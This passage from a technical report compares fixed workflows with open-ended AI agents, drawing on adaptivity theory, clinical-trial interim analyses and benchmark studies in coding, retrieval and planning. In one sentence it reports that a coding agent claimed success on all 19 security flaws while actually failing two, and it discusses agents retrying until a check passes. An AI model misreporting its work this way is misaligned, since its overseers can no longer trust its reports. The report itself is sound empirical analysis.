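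A skipping policy checks the clock before every job, so it may have hundreds of decision points. But a programmer can read the whole policy in a minute, because it is a list of jobs with one number beside each. Many agent tasks have the same cost structure, because a model call costs the same whether or not the result is useful.

### Rounds in covering problems

Decision points help most in covering problems, where a fixed order can use about *Q* times as many resources as an adaptive policy to reach a target of *Q*. Theorists divide policies for these problems into rounds. In each round, the policy works through a fixed order of items until it has covered a set amount, then uses all the results to choose the order for the next round. A one-round policy is a fixed plan, so a policy with *r* rounds has *r* − 1 decision points.

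*Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* proved that for independent items, *r* rounds cost about *Q*^(1/*r*) times as much as full adaptivity, apart from logarithmic factors. Ghuge and colleagues reduced those factors to log *Q*, which no longer depends on the number of items or their prices. For a target of 10,000, the main term falls quickly:

| Rounds | Decision points | *Q*^(1/*r*) |
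|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 |

The logarithm multiplies each figure by about 9, so the figures are useful for comparing designs but not for forecasting cost. The lower bound from the earlier paper is about *Q*^(1/*r*)/*r*³. Without constants, this is 12.5 for two rounds and less than 1 for four, so four rounds may do much better than the figure in the table.

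With four rounds, the first covers 90% of the target, the second covers 90% of the rest, and so on, so the agent first checks its results when most of the target is already covered. Early on, a fixed order wastes little because almost any item covers something new. Once only a few parts are missing, most items are useless, and it helps to know which parts those are.

In Ghuge and colleagues' experiments, the factors were far smaller than the theory allows. Six or seven rounds were nearly as good as full adaptivity on covering problems with about 1,200 items from real data sets, and about six rounds were enough for diagnosis problems with roughly 400 real scenarios or 10,000 artificial ones.

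Rounds also save time when the steps within a round can run in parallel. In the search for a bug among 1,000 untested versions, a two-round policy first tests 31 evenly spaced versions. This leaves at most 32 candidates, and 31 more tests identify the right one.

| Rounds | Tests needed at most | Time, if each test takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 62 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 28 | 3 hours |
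| 4 | 19 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 10 | 10 hours |

The fully adaptive search uses the fewest tests but takes the longest. If computers are cheap and the shop is losing money, two or three rounds may be the best choice.

### Interim looks in clinical trials

For decades, medical statisticians have used group-sequential trials, in which they analyze the results at a few planned times and stop early if the evidence is already strong. If they used the usual 5% threshold at every analysis, a useless treatment would have an 8% chance of passing at least one of two analyses, and a 14% chance with five. Each analysis therefore needs a stricter threshold.

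The table shows the standard calculation for the Pocock rule, a common design that uses the same threshold at each look at the data. The trial has a 5% overall false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. Without interim looks, it would need 1,000 patients.

| Analyses | Threshold at each | Maximum patients | Average patients if the treatment works as assumed |
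|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1,100 | 776 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 1,151 | 721 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1,183 | 697 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1,207 | 685 |

The first interim look reduces the average number of patients needed by 224, the second by 55, and the fourth by only 12. But if the treatment has no effect, the trial rarely stops early under this rule, and with two analyses it needs about 1,080 patients on average instead of 1,000. Many real trials also stop when success looks unlikely, which reduces this increase.

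Besides stopping, an adaptive trial may change the number of patients or drop a dose, for example, but only under rules that the statisticians wrote beforehand. *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*, the current international draft, limits adaptive design to "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from the trial. The draft comes from ICH, a council where drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines. According to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*, it advises companies to discuss the planned changes with regulators before the trial begins.

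The required proof is mostly about error rates. pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* lists control of false positives, appropriate estimates of the treatment effect and protection of the trial's integrity, along with clearer standards for documentation. Protecting integrity includes keeping some details of the trial secret. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advice in *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, if a trial is enlarged after an interim analysis, its hospitals could be told only that enrolment isn't complete, because the exact new enrolment target might let doctors guess how well the treatment was working.

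Companies have complained that adaptive designs seem to need more justification than non-adaptive ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Requiring more justification seems reasonable to me as a rule for regulators, since an adaptive design has more ways to produce a false positive.

ICH's E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), still appears to be a draft. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is labeled "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* names a different guideline as the one ICH adopted in June 2026, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports the adoption of another in November. The guidance to follow in the United States is therefore probably still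 the FDA's own final version, which replaced a 2010 version and is described in Mezher's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive Trial Designs* (2019).

Repeated looks cause the same problem for software agents. Suppose an automated check wrongly passes a faulty repair 5% of the time, and an agent may keep trying until the check passes. If the errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five faulty repairs will pass. A designer who allows retries should limit their number in advance and make the check strict enough for that many attempts.

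### Where to put decision points in an agent system

A decision point is worth roughly the chance that its result changes the next step, multiplied by the average benefit when it does. Suppose the agent that repairs the online shop must also correct the customer orders that the fault has damaged. The designer might estimate:

| Possible decision point | Chance of changing the next step | Average benefit if it does | Worth, before its price |
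|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the error log | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| After tidying the layout of the code | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| After testing the repair | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| Before changing the stored orders: is there a backup? | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |

Checking the error log is worth a decision point because the result will probably change what the agent does next. The backup check almost never changes what the agent does, but it is worth more than any of the others because the stakes are high. A designer who looked only at how often each check changed the agent's action would drop the backup check.

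The backup check also has to come before the irreversible action, because finding out that there is no backup doesn't help once the agent has overwritten the orders. Where possible, the designer can split such an action into a trial run that changes nothing, a decision point, and the real change.

Some systems check the result of every step but reconsider their plan only when something unexpected happens. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, built such an agent for tasks where one mistake can make success impossible. A language model proposes several plans, a conventional solver picks the best route through them, and the software forces the model to take the next planned action. If the result differs from the prediction, the agent makes a new plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle where a box pushed against a wall may be stuck for good, the system solved 46% of puzzles with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with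 38% without replanning. Each figure has a margin of about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Without the solver and the forced actions, replanning raised success from 11% to 37%, a much clearer gain. Replanning probably helps most when the original plan is poor. It can't help if the unexpected step has already made success impossible, so irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.

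The theory also suggests how to space the looks when a task has a budget or a target. In both the knapsack script and the covering rounds, each block uses a set share of what is left, so the looks get closer together towards the end. An agent with a one-hour limit and three looks could follow the knapsack rule by planning each block to take a fifth of the remaining time, starting with 12 minutes. If the work takes as long as expected, the looks come after about 12, 22 and 29 minutes, and the agent finishes after about 35. The other 25 minutes are a margin against overruns, which the rule needs because it was designed for the version of the knapsack problem in which an overflow loses everything.

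Having few decision points keeps a system predictable only if the options at each point are also limited. Three points with three prewritten options each give 27 possible paths, which a person can review one by one. If a language model can write any command at a decision point, even one such point creates too many paths to review.

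## Measuring fixed workflows against open-ended agents

The theorems compare ideal policies, but a designer chooses between real systems, and either a fixed workflow or an agent can perform better, whatever the size of the adaptivity gap. For a task that no bound covers, the most reliable way to compare them is to build both and run them on the same cases.

Most workflows in published comparisons have a few decision points, such as a retry after a failed check. The agents are usually ReAct loops, in which a language model reasons in writing, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Engineers call the code around the model a harness or scaffold.

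### Running a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both designs the same model, tools, cases and scoring. Equal scoring is harder than it sounds. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) compared an agent that wrote a whole data pipeline and then repaired it with a more structured workflow. Both systems built pipelines for customers of the software company Digibee, and they were tested on 32 cases that had not been used to tune either system. When every pipeline had to satisfy the company's automatic validator, the workflow passed 9 percentage points less often than the agent, because the validator wrongly rejected a construct that appeared mostly in the workflow's pipelines. When every pipeline had to pass the workflow's own test instead, the workflow passed 11 points more often. Each difference was statistically significant on its own. The main scoring rule, which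 ignored the validator's known false alarms, showed no clear difference.

Runs that produce nothing must count as failures. Leaving them out favours whichever system gives up sooner.

The two designs also need equal tuning, on cases separate from the final test. If one has been tuned for weeks and the other uses default settings, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning. For example, an earlier version of Digibee's agent kept testing finished pipelines until it ran out of tokens, because a stop condition didn't trigger. Fixing that fault roughly halved the agent's cost without changing its success rate.

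Language models give different results from run to run, so each design should attempt each case several times. It also helps to compare the designs case by case, since some cases are hard for both. For a single run of each design on *n* cases, let *w* be the number that only the workflow solved and *a* the number that only the agent solved:

```
difference in success rate  =  (w − a) / n
standard error              ≈  √(w + a) / n
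```

Suppose that out of 200 cases, the workflow alone solves 24 and the agent alone solves 16. The workflow leads by 4 points, but the standard error is 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. With 800 cases in the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the lead would be fairly convincing. Running the same 200 cases four times each helps less, because it averages out the model's randomness but not the chance variation in which cases are in the set.

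Finally, the comparison should report cost alongside every success rate. Dividing the cost per run by the success rate gives the cost per success, which is a reasonable summary if failures do no harm and are easy to notice. The comparison should also include a single model call with no tools, because it sometimes beats both designs.

### Nineteen tasks with the same model

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, ran one of the broadest comparisons so far. Their team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, spent about six weeks building workflows by hand for 19 tasks. They then gave the same tools to a ReAct loop and ran everything with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Many of the tools were themselves model calls that saw only part of the problem. The table shows the share of correct answers on some of the tasks:

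| Task | Workflow | Agent loop | One model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company finances (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Applying tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Working with medical records (MedAgentBench) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Finding a meeting time in several calendars | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Working out a date from a description | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Maths problems about tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
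| Customer service for a shop (τ-bench) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The workflow was more accurate on 12 tasks and the agent on 7. The workflow was cheaper on all 19, though on the medical records it saved only a cent per 100 cases. A correct answer cost about 1.1 cents with the workflow and 3.0 cents with the agent. A designer could therefore run the workflow twice for the price of one agent run and have money left to compare the two answers.

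Two tasks, financial questions and tax rules, account for more than half of the difference in average accuracy. Without them, the averages are 0.64 and 0.60. On the penguin questions, one plain model call did much better than either design, at about a quarter of the workflow's cost. The penguin table fits easily into a prompt, so there was little to gain from dividing the problem into steps.

Kumar and colleagues tuned the workflows more than the agent. They adjusted each workflow on practice cases, while the agent had a default prompt and tools designed with the workflow in mind. The agent's tool calls often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly. More tuning would probably have reduced these errors, but Kumar and colleagues note that tuning agents is slow and expensive, and a few badly planned experiments cost them hundreds of dollars.

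A follow-up on eight of the tasks suggests that the agent's performance depends heavily on its tools. Kumar and colleagues had a model find recurring reasoning steps in records of earlier runs and turn them into new tools. The agent's average score rose from 0.44 with the hand-built tools to 0.54 with the new ones, almost matching the hand-built workflow's 0.55. But its cost rose from $1.15 to $11.17 per 100 cases, mostly because of one task about National Basketball Association rules. The workflow cost $0.49 per 100 cases.

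The best results came from workflows that a stronger model had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly revised a workflow after seeing its failures, and the best version of this method averaged 0.76 on the eight tasks. For three of the tasks, the automatic methods found programs that used no language model. On trip planning, accuracy rose from 0.21 to 1.00 and the cost of model calls fell to zero. These programs extract facts from the question by matching patterns in the text, so they may fail on questions worded differently, although most of them worked on new questions from the same benchmark. For tasks like these, it makes sense to have a strong model write the plan once instead of having a model choose the steps on every run. The designer can then read the plan before anyone relies on it.

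DeepSeek-V3.1 came out in 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes with tools, so the averages are weak evidence of how an agent would score today. The low cost of the workflows is more likely to last, because an agent has to reread its growing history at every step.

### An agent that caught up at a price

Digibee's comparison shows how quickly such results can change. The agent, which was already in use by customers, wrote a complete pipeline with a strong model and then repaired it until it passed a validator and a test run. The new workflow divides the job up:

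1. A strong model plans the skeleton of the pipeline, including its branches and loops.
2. Ordinary code corrects the structural mistakes that the model tends to make.
3. A smaller model fills in the settings of each step, seeing only what that step needs. Many of these calls run in parallel.
4. The validator and a test run look for errors, and the software sends each error back to the step that caused it, for at most five rounds of correction.

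Both systems react to test results, so this is a comparison between a design with limited adaptivity and a freer one. Both used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the strong model and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the small one. Chaves and colleagues ran them on the same 35 development cases in late October and again in mid-November 2026:

| | Workflow, October | Agent, October | Workflow, November | Agent, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
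| Pipelines that passed | 96% | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| Relative cost per case | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 1.88 |
| Minutes per case | 6.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 17.6 |

In October, the workflow's pass rate was 12 percentage points higher than the agent's, and it cost 49% less. Three weeks later, its pass rate was no longer higher, but it cost 74% less. The workflow's cost had hardly changed, while the agent's had risen. Digibee's engineers had allowed the agent more rounds of correction, and on the larger set of cases its calls to the small model rose from 10 per case to 29. The extra calls probably explain the agent's higher success rate, but the test environment had also changed, so the cause isn't certain.

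The agent could match the workflow's accuracy with a larger budget, but readers might have concluded that the workflow was more accurate if the team had published only the October results. A comparison at one budget can't show whether a larger one would close the gap, so it is worth running each design at two or three budgets where possible.

The same people developed both systems, and a pipeline "passes" if it runs with simulated services, even if it doesn't do what the customer wanted. Still, the cost difference is large and appeared in both campaigns. Digibee made the workflow its standard builder on November 16 and kept the agent as a fallback.

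### Retrieval, step by step

An agent can do better than a fixed workflow at one step and worse at the next, and overall scores can hide this. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) tested the steps separately for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. Their fixed pipeline decides whether a question needs a search, rewrites the question, retrieves documents and sorts them by relevance. In the agent version, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and whether to search again.

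The agent was slightly better than the pipeline at recognizing questions that needed a search in two narrow fields, finance and English grammar. It was much worse when checking factual claims of any kind, with an F1 score, which combines missed and unnecessary searches, of 65 compared with the pipeline's 88. The agent ran a search for only 49% of the claims that needed one, which suggests that missed searches lowered its score, although Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the result to unnecessary ones.

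The agent phrased searches better than the pipeline did. Over four data sets, it averaged 55.6 and the pipeline 52.8 on a 100-point scale of how well the retrieved documents are ranked. Most of the difference came from a set of general questions, where the agent led by 8 points. On financial questions the two scored about the same, and searching with the user's own words worked better than either.

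Adding a separate model to sort the documents put the pipeline ahead of the agent. The pipeline scored 49.5 on two data sets, compared with 43.9 for the agent, which could only search again. The agent searched again just 10% of the time, and about half the documents it then found were the same as before.

The agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. In tests with models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models improved both designs by about the same amount. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend combining the two designs by adding a fixed sorting step to the agent. This adds little overhead and replaces a decision that the agent makes badly.

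### Small differences on video questions

*Watching, Reasoning and Searching* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VideoDR, a set of 500 questions that require clues from a video and facts from the web. For example, a model may have to recognize a museum in a video and then look up the catalogue number of one of its exhibits. In the fixed workflow, a model writes down the visual clues and then searches the web using only that text. The agent keeps the video in its context while it searches.

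| Model | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.6% | 33.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 16.0% | 15.4% |

With 500 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. The results show a weak pattern by difficulty. The agent did better with five of the six models on questions most people got right, but worse with four of the six on the questions people found hardest. Liu and colleagues think agents lose track of the original clues during long searches.

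Both designs choose each search after reading the results of the last one, so we can learn little from this comparison about the value of adapting the searches. It mainly tests whether writing down the clues first helps, and on average this made hardly any difference.

### When the workflow is made of agents

Some workflows divide a task among several agents with fixed roles. They have more structure than a single agent loop but not necessarily less freedom, so comparing the two does not show how fixed plans perform against open-ended agents.

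*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six multi-agent designs on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. All used GPT-4.1, and each ran three times. The single agent solved 76.7%. EvoAgent, a multi-agent design that revises its own agents' instructions, solved 79.7% but used 27% more tokens. The other five designs scored 2 to 9 points below the single agent.

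Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. ChatEval, in which several agents discuss an answer, scored 85% on following detailed instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent. On competition mathematics it scored 4%, compared with 49% for the single agent. It also used more than four times as many tokens overall. Fu and colleagues checked 371 of its answers to school mathematics problems and found that the discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong ones.

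The ranking changed again on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, file reading and other tools, and EvoAgent lost its lead. Jarvis, which plans the subtasks before carrying them out, had scored 7 points below the single agent on the ten benchmarks. On GAIA it solved 47% of the questions, compared with 38% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Fu and colleagues ran GAIA only once, so these figures are less certain than the others, but planning ahead may well be more useful when a task has many stages.

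*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) reports a similar reversal on questions about long documents. With a small model, a single agent beat an automatically generated multi-agent workflow 48% to 40.5% on one data set and 38% to 33% on another. On a harder data set the researchers built themselves, the workflow led by 39 points when both had the same computing budget. This result shows that some tasks favor the workflow, but not that such tasks are common.

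Simple loops can also be much cheaper than multi-agent workflows. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate a physics program from Fortran to C++. In the loop, one agent translated files and another reviewed the work. In the multi-agent workflow, several agents translated files in parallel and another combined the results. In the most closely matched comparison, both designs used Claude Opus 5, finished the same 15 files and took 69 minutes. The loop cost $17.76 and the workflow cost $43.68.

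That figure makes the loop look better than it should, because the software had saved notes from an earlier run that helped the loop avoid some awkward files. A repeat without the notes cost $1.88 per file, or 65% of the workflow's $2.91, though it also translated some of the files that the first run had avoided. Across all fourteen runs, a version of the loop with limits enforced in software cost about a third as much per file as the multi-agent workflow. The files were short compared with the background material that an agent had to read before translating one, so working in parallel mostly meant paying to read the same material many times.

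### Software repair from Agentless to minimal loops

Researchers have tested both designs on software repair for longer than on most tasks. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from twelve Python projects. A system has to change the code to pass tests that the system can't see.

In 2024, the fixed pipeline Agentless looked like a strong argument against agents. It locates the fault, writes possible repairs and checks them, always in that order. Its rival, SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and editing tools and lets it decide what to do. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, collected scores for these and later systems:

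| Model | Structured workflow | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Agentless 38.8% | SWE-agent 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless 50.8%, PatchPilot 53.6% | SWE-agent with added tools 49.0%, OpenHands 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no result listed | mini-SWE-agent 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no result listed | mini-SWE-agent 76.8%, OpenHands 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no result listed | mini-SWE-agent 82.0% |
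| GPT-5.5 | no result listed | mini-SWE-agent 82.6% |

The pipeline solved 78 more problems than the agent with GPT-4o, but the two were about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026, mini-SWE-agent, a loop of roughly 100 lines of code, solved 82% of problems with Claude Opus 4.7.

The model and the design changed at the same time, so the difference can't be credited to the agent design alone. The same minimal loop solved 53% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so better models raised its score by 29 points without any change of design, though the settings for how long the models reasoned also differed. The table has no score for Agentless with Opus 4.7, which might be 65% or 80%. Guo and colleagues warn that the scores come from many sources, with different settings and numbers of attempts, and are not a controlled experiment.

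Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, came closer to separating the two effects. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model for a workflow like Agentless, then trained it further on about 5,000 recorded agent runs so it could work in a loop. The workflow version solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified and the agent version 48.6%.

The workflow made many more attempts than the agent, however. It wrote 40 repairs and 40 tests for each problem, ran the tests on the repairs and submitted the repair with the best results. With one repair and one test, it solved 48.0%, almost exactly the same as the agent. Its advantage therefore came from producing many candidates and choosing between them once, at the end. In principle, a designer could do the same with an agent. Yang and colleagues found that at least one of ten agent attempts was correct for 74.0% of the problems, while the workflow needed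 thirty attempts to reach 73.8%. To benefit from this, the designer would need a reliable way to recognize the correct attempt.

The workflow training also helped the model learn to work as an agent. It then needed only about one forty-eighth as much agent training data to match the original base model's best single-attempt score. Locating a fault and writing a repair are useful skills in either design. Agent loops may also have done so badly in 2024 because models had little training in using tools over many steps.

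### Newer comparisons with the same model

Agents have mostly done better in more recent coding tests. *OmniCode* (2026) compares SWE-agent with Aider, a pipeline-based tool, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. SWE-agent outperformed Aider on most programming languages and task types, including fixing bugs, writing tests and responding to reviewers' comments. Aider was competitive mainly on simpler tasks that needed less trial and error.

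*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) compares ways of repairing 19 security flaws with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired more flaws than a fixed workflow or the specialized agents. It failed on two but reported success on all 19. The specialized single agent repaired 12 with GPT-5 and 13 with Sonnet 4.5, while a multi-agent version repaired 13 with GPT-5 and 8 with Sonnet 4.5. With so few cases, only the larger differences mean much, but the multi-agent version's gap between models suggests that a harness may suit one model and not another.

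In machine-learning engineering, the advantage of a fixed structure seems to shrink as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that a hand-designed search procedure helped weaker models, but stronger models did as well or better without it in a single coding session. The paper suggests this is because developers now train models to do what the search procedure once did for them.

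*OOPMAS* (2026) reports a similar change on a mixed set of problems. It compares AFlow, which searches for one good workflow in advance, with a system that writes a new workflow for every question. With GPT-5-nano, the single workflow scored 65% and the new workflows 51%, because the small model wrote unreliable code. With GPT-5.2, the new workflows scored 92% and the single workflow about 65%. The single workflow scored about the same with a much stronger model, even though AFlow repeated its search for that model. Either no single workflow suits such varied questions or the search failed to find one that does, and a designer would want to know which before giving up on workflows.

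However, better models don't always make the scaffold less important. Before running the tests in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published a prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The paper tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in three designs: a ReAct loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a multi-agent design with a planner, an actor and a rater. The prediction was wrong. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured designs than any other Anthropic model. The multi-agent design beat the plain loop for the Anthropic models but not for those from Google and OpenAI. A designer who switches model providers may therefore have to repeat the comparison.

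Two further results help explain where the benefit of an agent loop comes from. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on software repair, with limits on running code that ranged from a complete ban to free use. The limits made no statistically reliable difference to the share of bugs the agents fixed. Even under a ban, the agents could read one file and then decide which to open next, so for these bugs most of the benefit of adapting may come from finding the right code. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested the narrower job of writing a single method, which requires less searching. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for agent work scored 67 with no agent loop, 40 with a ten-step loop and 64 with a 75-step loop. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 6 without the loop to 25 with ten steps.

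Comparing one workflow with one agent can also be misleading because agents differ so much. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with scores in at least three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The median difference between a model's best and worst harness was 14 points. That is larger than the average advantage of workflows over the agent loop in Kumar and colleagues' study, so a poor harness could easily reverse such a result.

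### Which tasks favour each design

Workflows have done best on tasks such as financial questions, tax rules and data pipelines, where every case needs much the same steps and someone can write them down in advance. The designer already knows the procedure, so an agent has little to discover, and each extra decision is another chance to make a mistake. Most of these workflows are also considerably cheaper to run. Workflows' advantage is likely to be larger with a small model.

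Agents have done best when the useful next step depends on what the last one revealed and nobody could list the possibilities beforehand. Finding a fault in a large program is the clearest example, as the theory would suggest, and searching for answers to very varied questions is a weaker one. With strong models, the evidence for agents in software repair is fairly good, but it comes from a handful of direct comparisons and a leaderboard on which workflows have almost disappeared. Researchers may have stopped entering workflows because they performed worse or because agent loops were easier to build.

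Many real tasks contain both kinds of work. For the faulty online shop, the measurements support using an agent to read the code and write the repair, and using scripts for the rest. If the agent's first repair is often wrong, collecting several attempts and choosing between them by testing may work better than letting one attempt run longer.

Nearly all of these comparisons count every failure equally and take place where an agent can't do lasting damage. They measure each design's success rate and running cost, but provide almost no evidence about serious failures. They also go out of date quickly, as Digibee's did within three weeks. A designer who keeps the test cases and scoring code can repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, for little more than the cost of the runs.

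## Finding out whether an agent uses what it observes

An agent may score no better than a workflow because the task offers little to gain from adapting, or because the agent made poor use of what it observed. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, but it is worth finding out because a better agent would help only in the second case.

### Ideal and actual gains

The adaptivity gap compares ADAPT(*I*) with FIXED(*I*), the values of the best policies that could exist. A designer compares a real agent with a real plan, and both usually fall short of the ideal:

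```
agent − plan  =  [ADAPT(I) − FIXED(I)]  −  agent's shortfall  +  plan's shortfall
```

The part in brackets is never negative, since an ideal adaptive policy could copy the plan. But the agent's shortfall can be larger than this, and the theorems put no limit on it.

In the running example, the ideal policy follows the 90% accurate test and earns 90, while the best fixed plan earns 50. Suppose a real agent does the test, but in half of its runs it repairs A whatever the result. It earns 70 on average, so it misses half of the possible gain over the fixed plan.

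### An agent that could have copied the plan

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying argument to real systems. It gave language models 50 planning tasks described in ordinary language, such as assigning hospital patients to beds. Software can check every action against a formal model of the task, which the language model can't see.

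Each language model attempted the tasks in two ways. Offline, it read the description and wrote a complete plan. Online, it worked as an agent, using some calls to inspect the situation and others to change it. Any action that broke a rule ended the run.

The agent always has a safe option:

1. Use four calls to read the full description.
2. Write a complete plan internally, exactly as the offline planner would.
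3. Carry out the plan, one call per step, and submit the result.

A plan with *n* steps takes *n* + 5 calls this way. Agents had at least 20 calls per solvable task, and more if the shortest solution was long, so every successful offline plan would have fitted within the limit. An agent that works like this therefore succeeds at least as often as the offline planner. If a real agent does worse, the cause must be its design, either what it inspects or when it commits to an action.

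All four models did worse as agents. The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each one completed:

| Model | Offline, simplest prompt | Offline, best of six prompts | Best of three agent designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

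With one run per task, luck could explain the difference for a single model, but it is less likely to explain all four.

The agents rarely checked the situation before acting: only 7.3% of their actions came after a fresh check, and an average run had 5.8 actions and 0.5 checks. Rule-breaking actions ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. But too little checking can't be the whole explanation, because the offline planners did better without checking anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

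The descriptions of these tasks leave nothing uncertain, so even an ideal agent would gain nothing by adapting, and the test measures only what a model loses by working step by step. A designer can avoid much of that loss by having the model write a whole plan first and replan only after a surprise, as Jeong and colleagues' system does.

The models are old and were not trained for long reasoning. Current models would surely score higher, but they might improve as planners as much as they do as agents.

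### When an assumption stops being true

Observations are more useful when the world has changed since someone wrote the description. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with command-line agents in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took a successful run, found a condition the agent had relied on without being told about it, and changed that condition. For example, if the agent had saved its output in a folder it assumed was writable, they might make that folder read-only. The instructions and scoring stayed the same, and the agent wasn't told about the change in advance.

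They kept a change only if the original solution then failed and an adapted one worked. This produced 345 pairs of tasks from three sources. Seven models attempted each version five times. These are the results for the largest source, with 140 pairs:

| Model | Success, unchanged | Success, changed | Break-even share of changed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 8% |
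| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 44% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 60% |

The last column isn't from the paper but follows from its figures. It compares each agent with a script that replays the original solution, which always works when nothing has changed and always fails when something has. If *b* is the agent's success rate on unchanged tasks and *c* its rate on changed ones, the agent does better than the script when the share of changed runs is above

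```
(1 − b) / (1 − b + c)
```

GPT-5.5 scores 22.5 points lower when conditions change, but it still beats a perfect script if as few as one run in 25 involves such a change. Mistral Large 3 beats the script only if conditions change in most runs. A large drop in an agent's score is therefore not a reason to prefer a fixed plan, whose score may drop much further. These proportions would differ if the changes were easier or harder than the ones tested.

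Singh and colleagues also ran the changed tasks with instructions that stated the change but gave no advice on how to handle it. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, ranging from 59% to 82% across models. Average success on changed tasks was 53% without this information, so the recovery implies roughly 75% with it. Most of the loss therefore came from having to work out what had changed, and the rest came from tasks that were harder even when the agent knew.

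### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To use an unexpected result, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause and change its approach. Singh and colleagues had a language model read the runs and judge how far each one got. Subtracting the share that reached each stage from the share that reached the one before shows roughly where the runs on changed tasks failed:

| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
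|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the change | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| Recognized it but did not diagnose it | 2.1% | 24.7% |
| Diagnosed it but did not revise the approach | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Revised the approach but still failed | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Succeeded | 74.5% | 35.5% |

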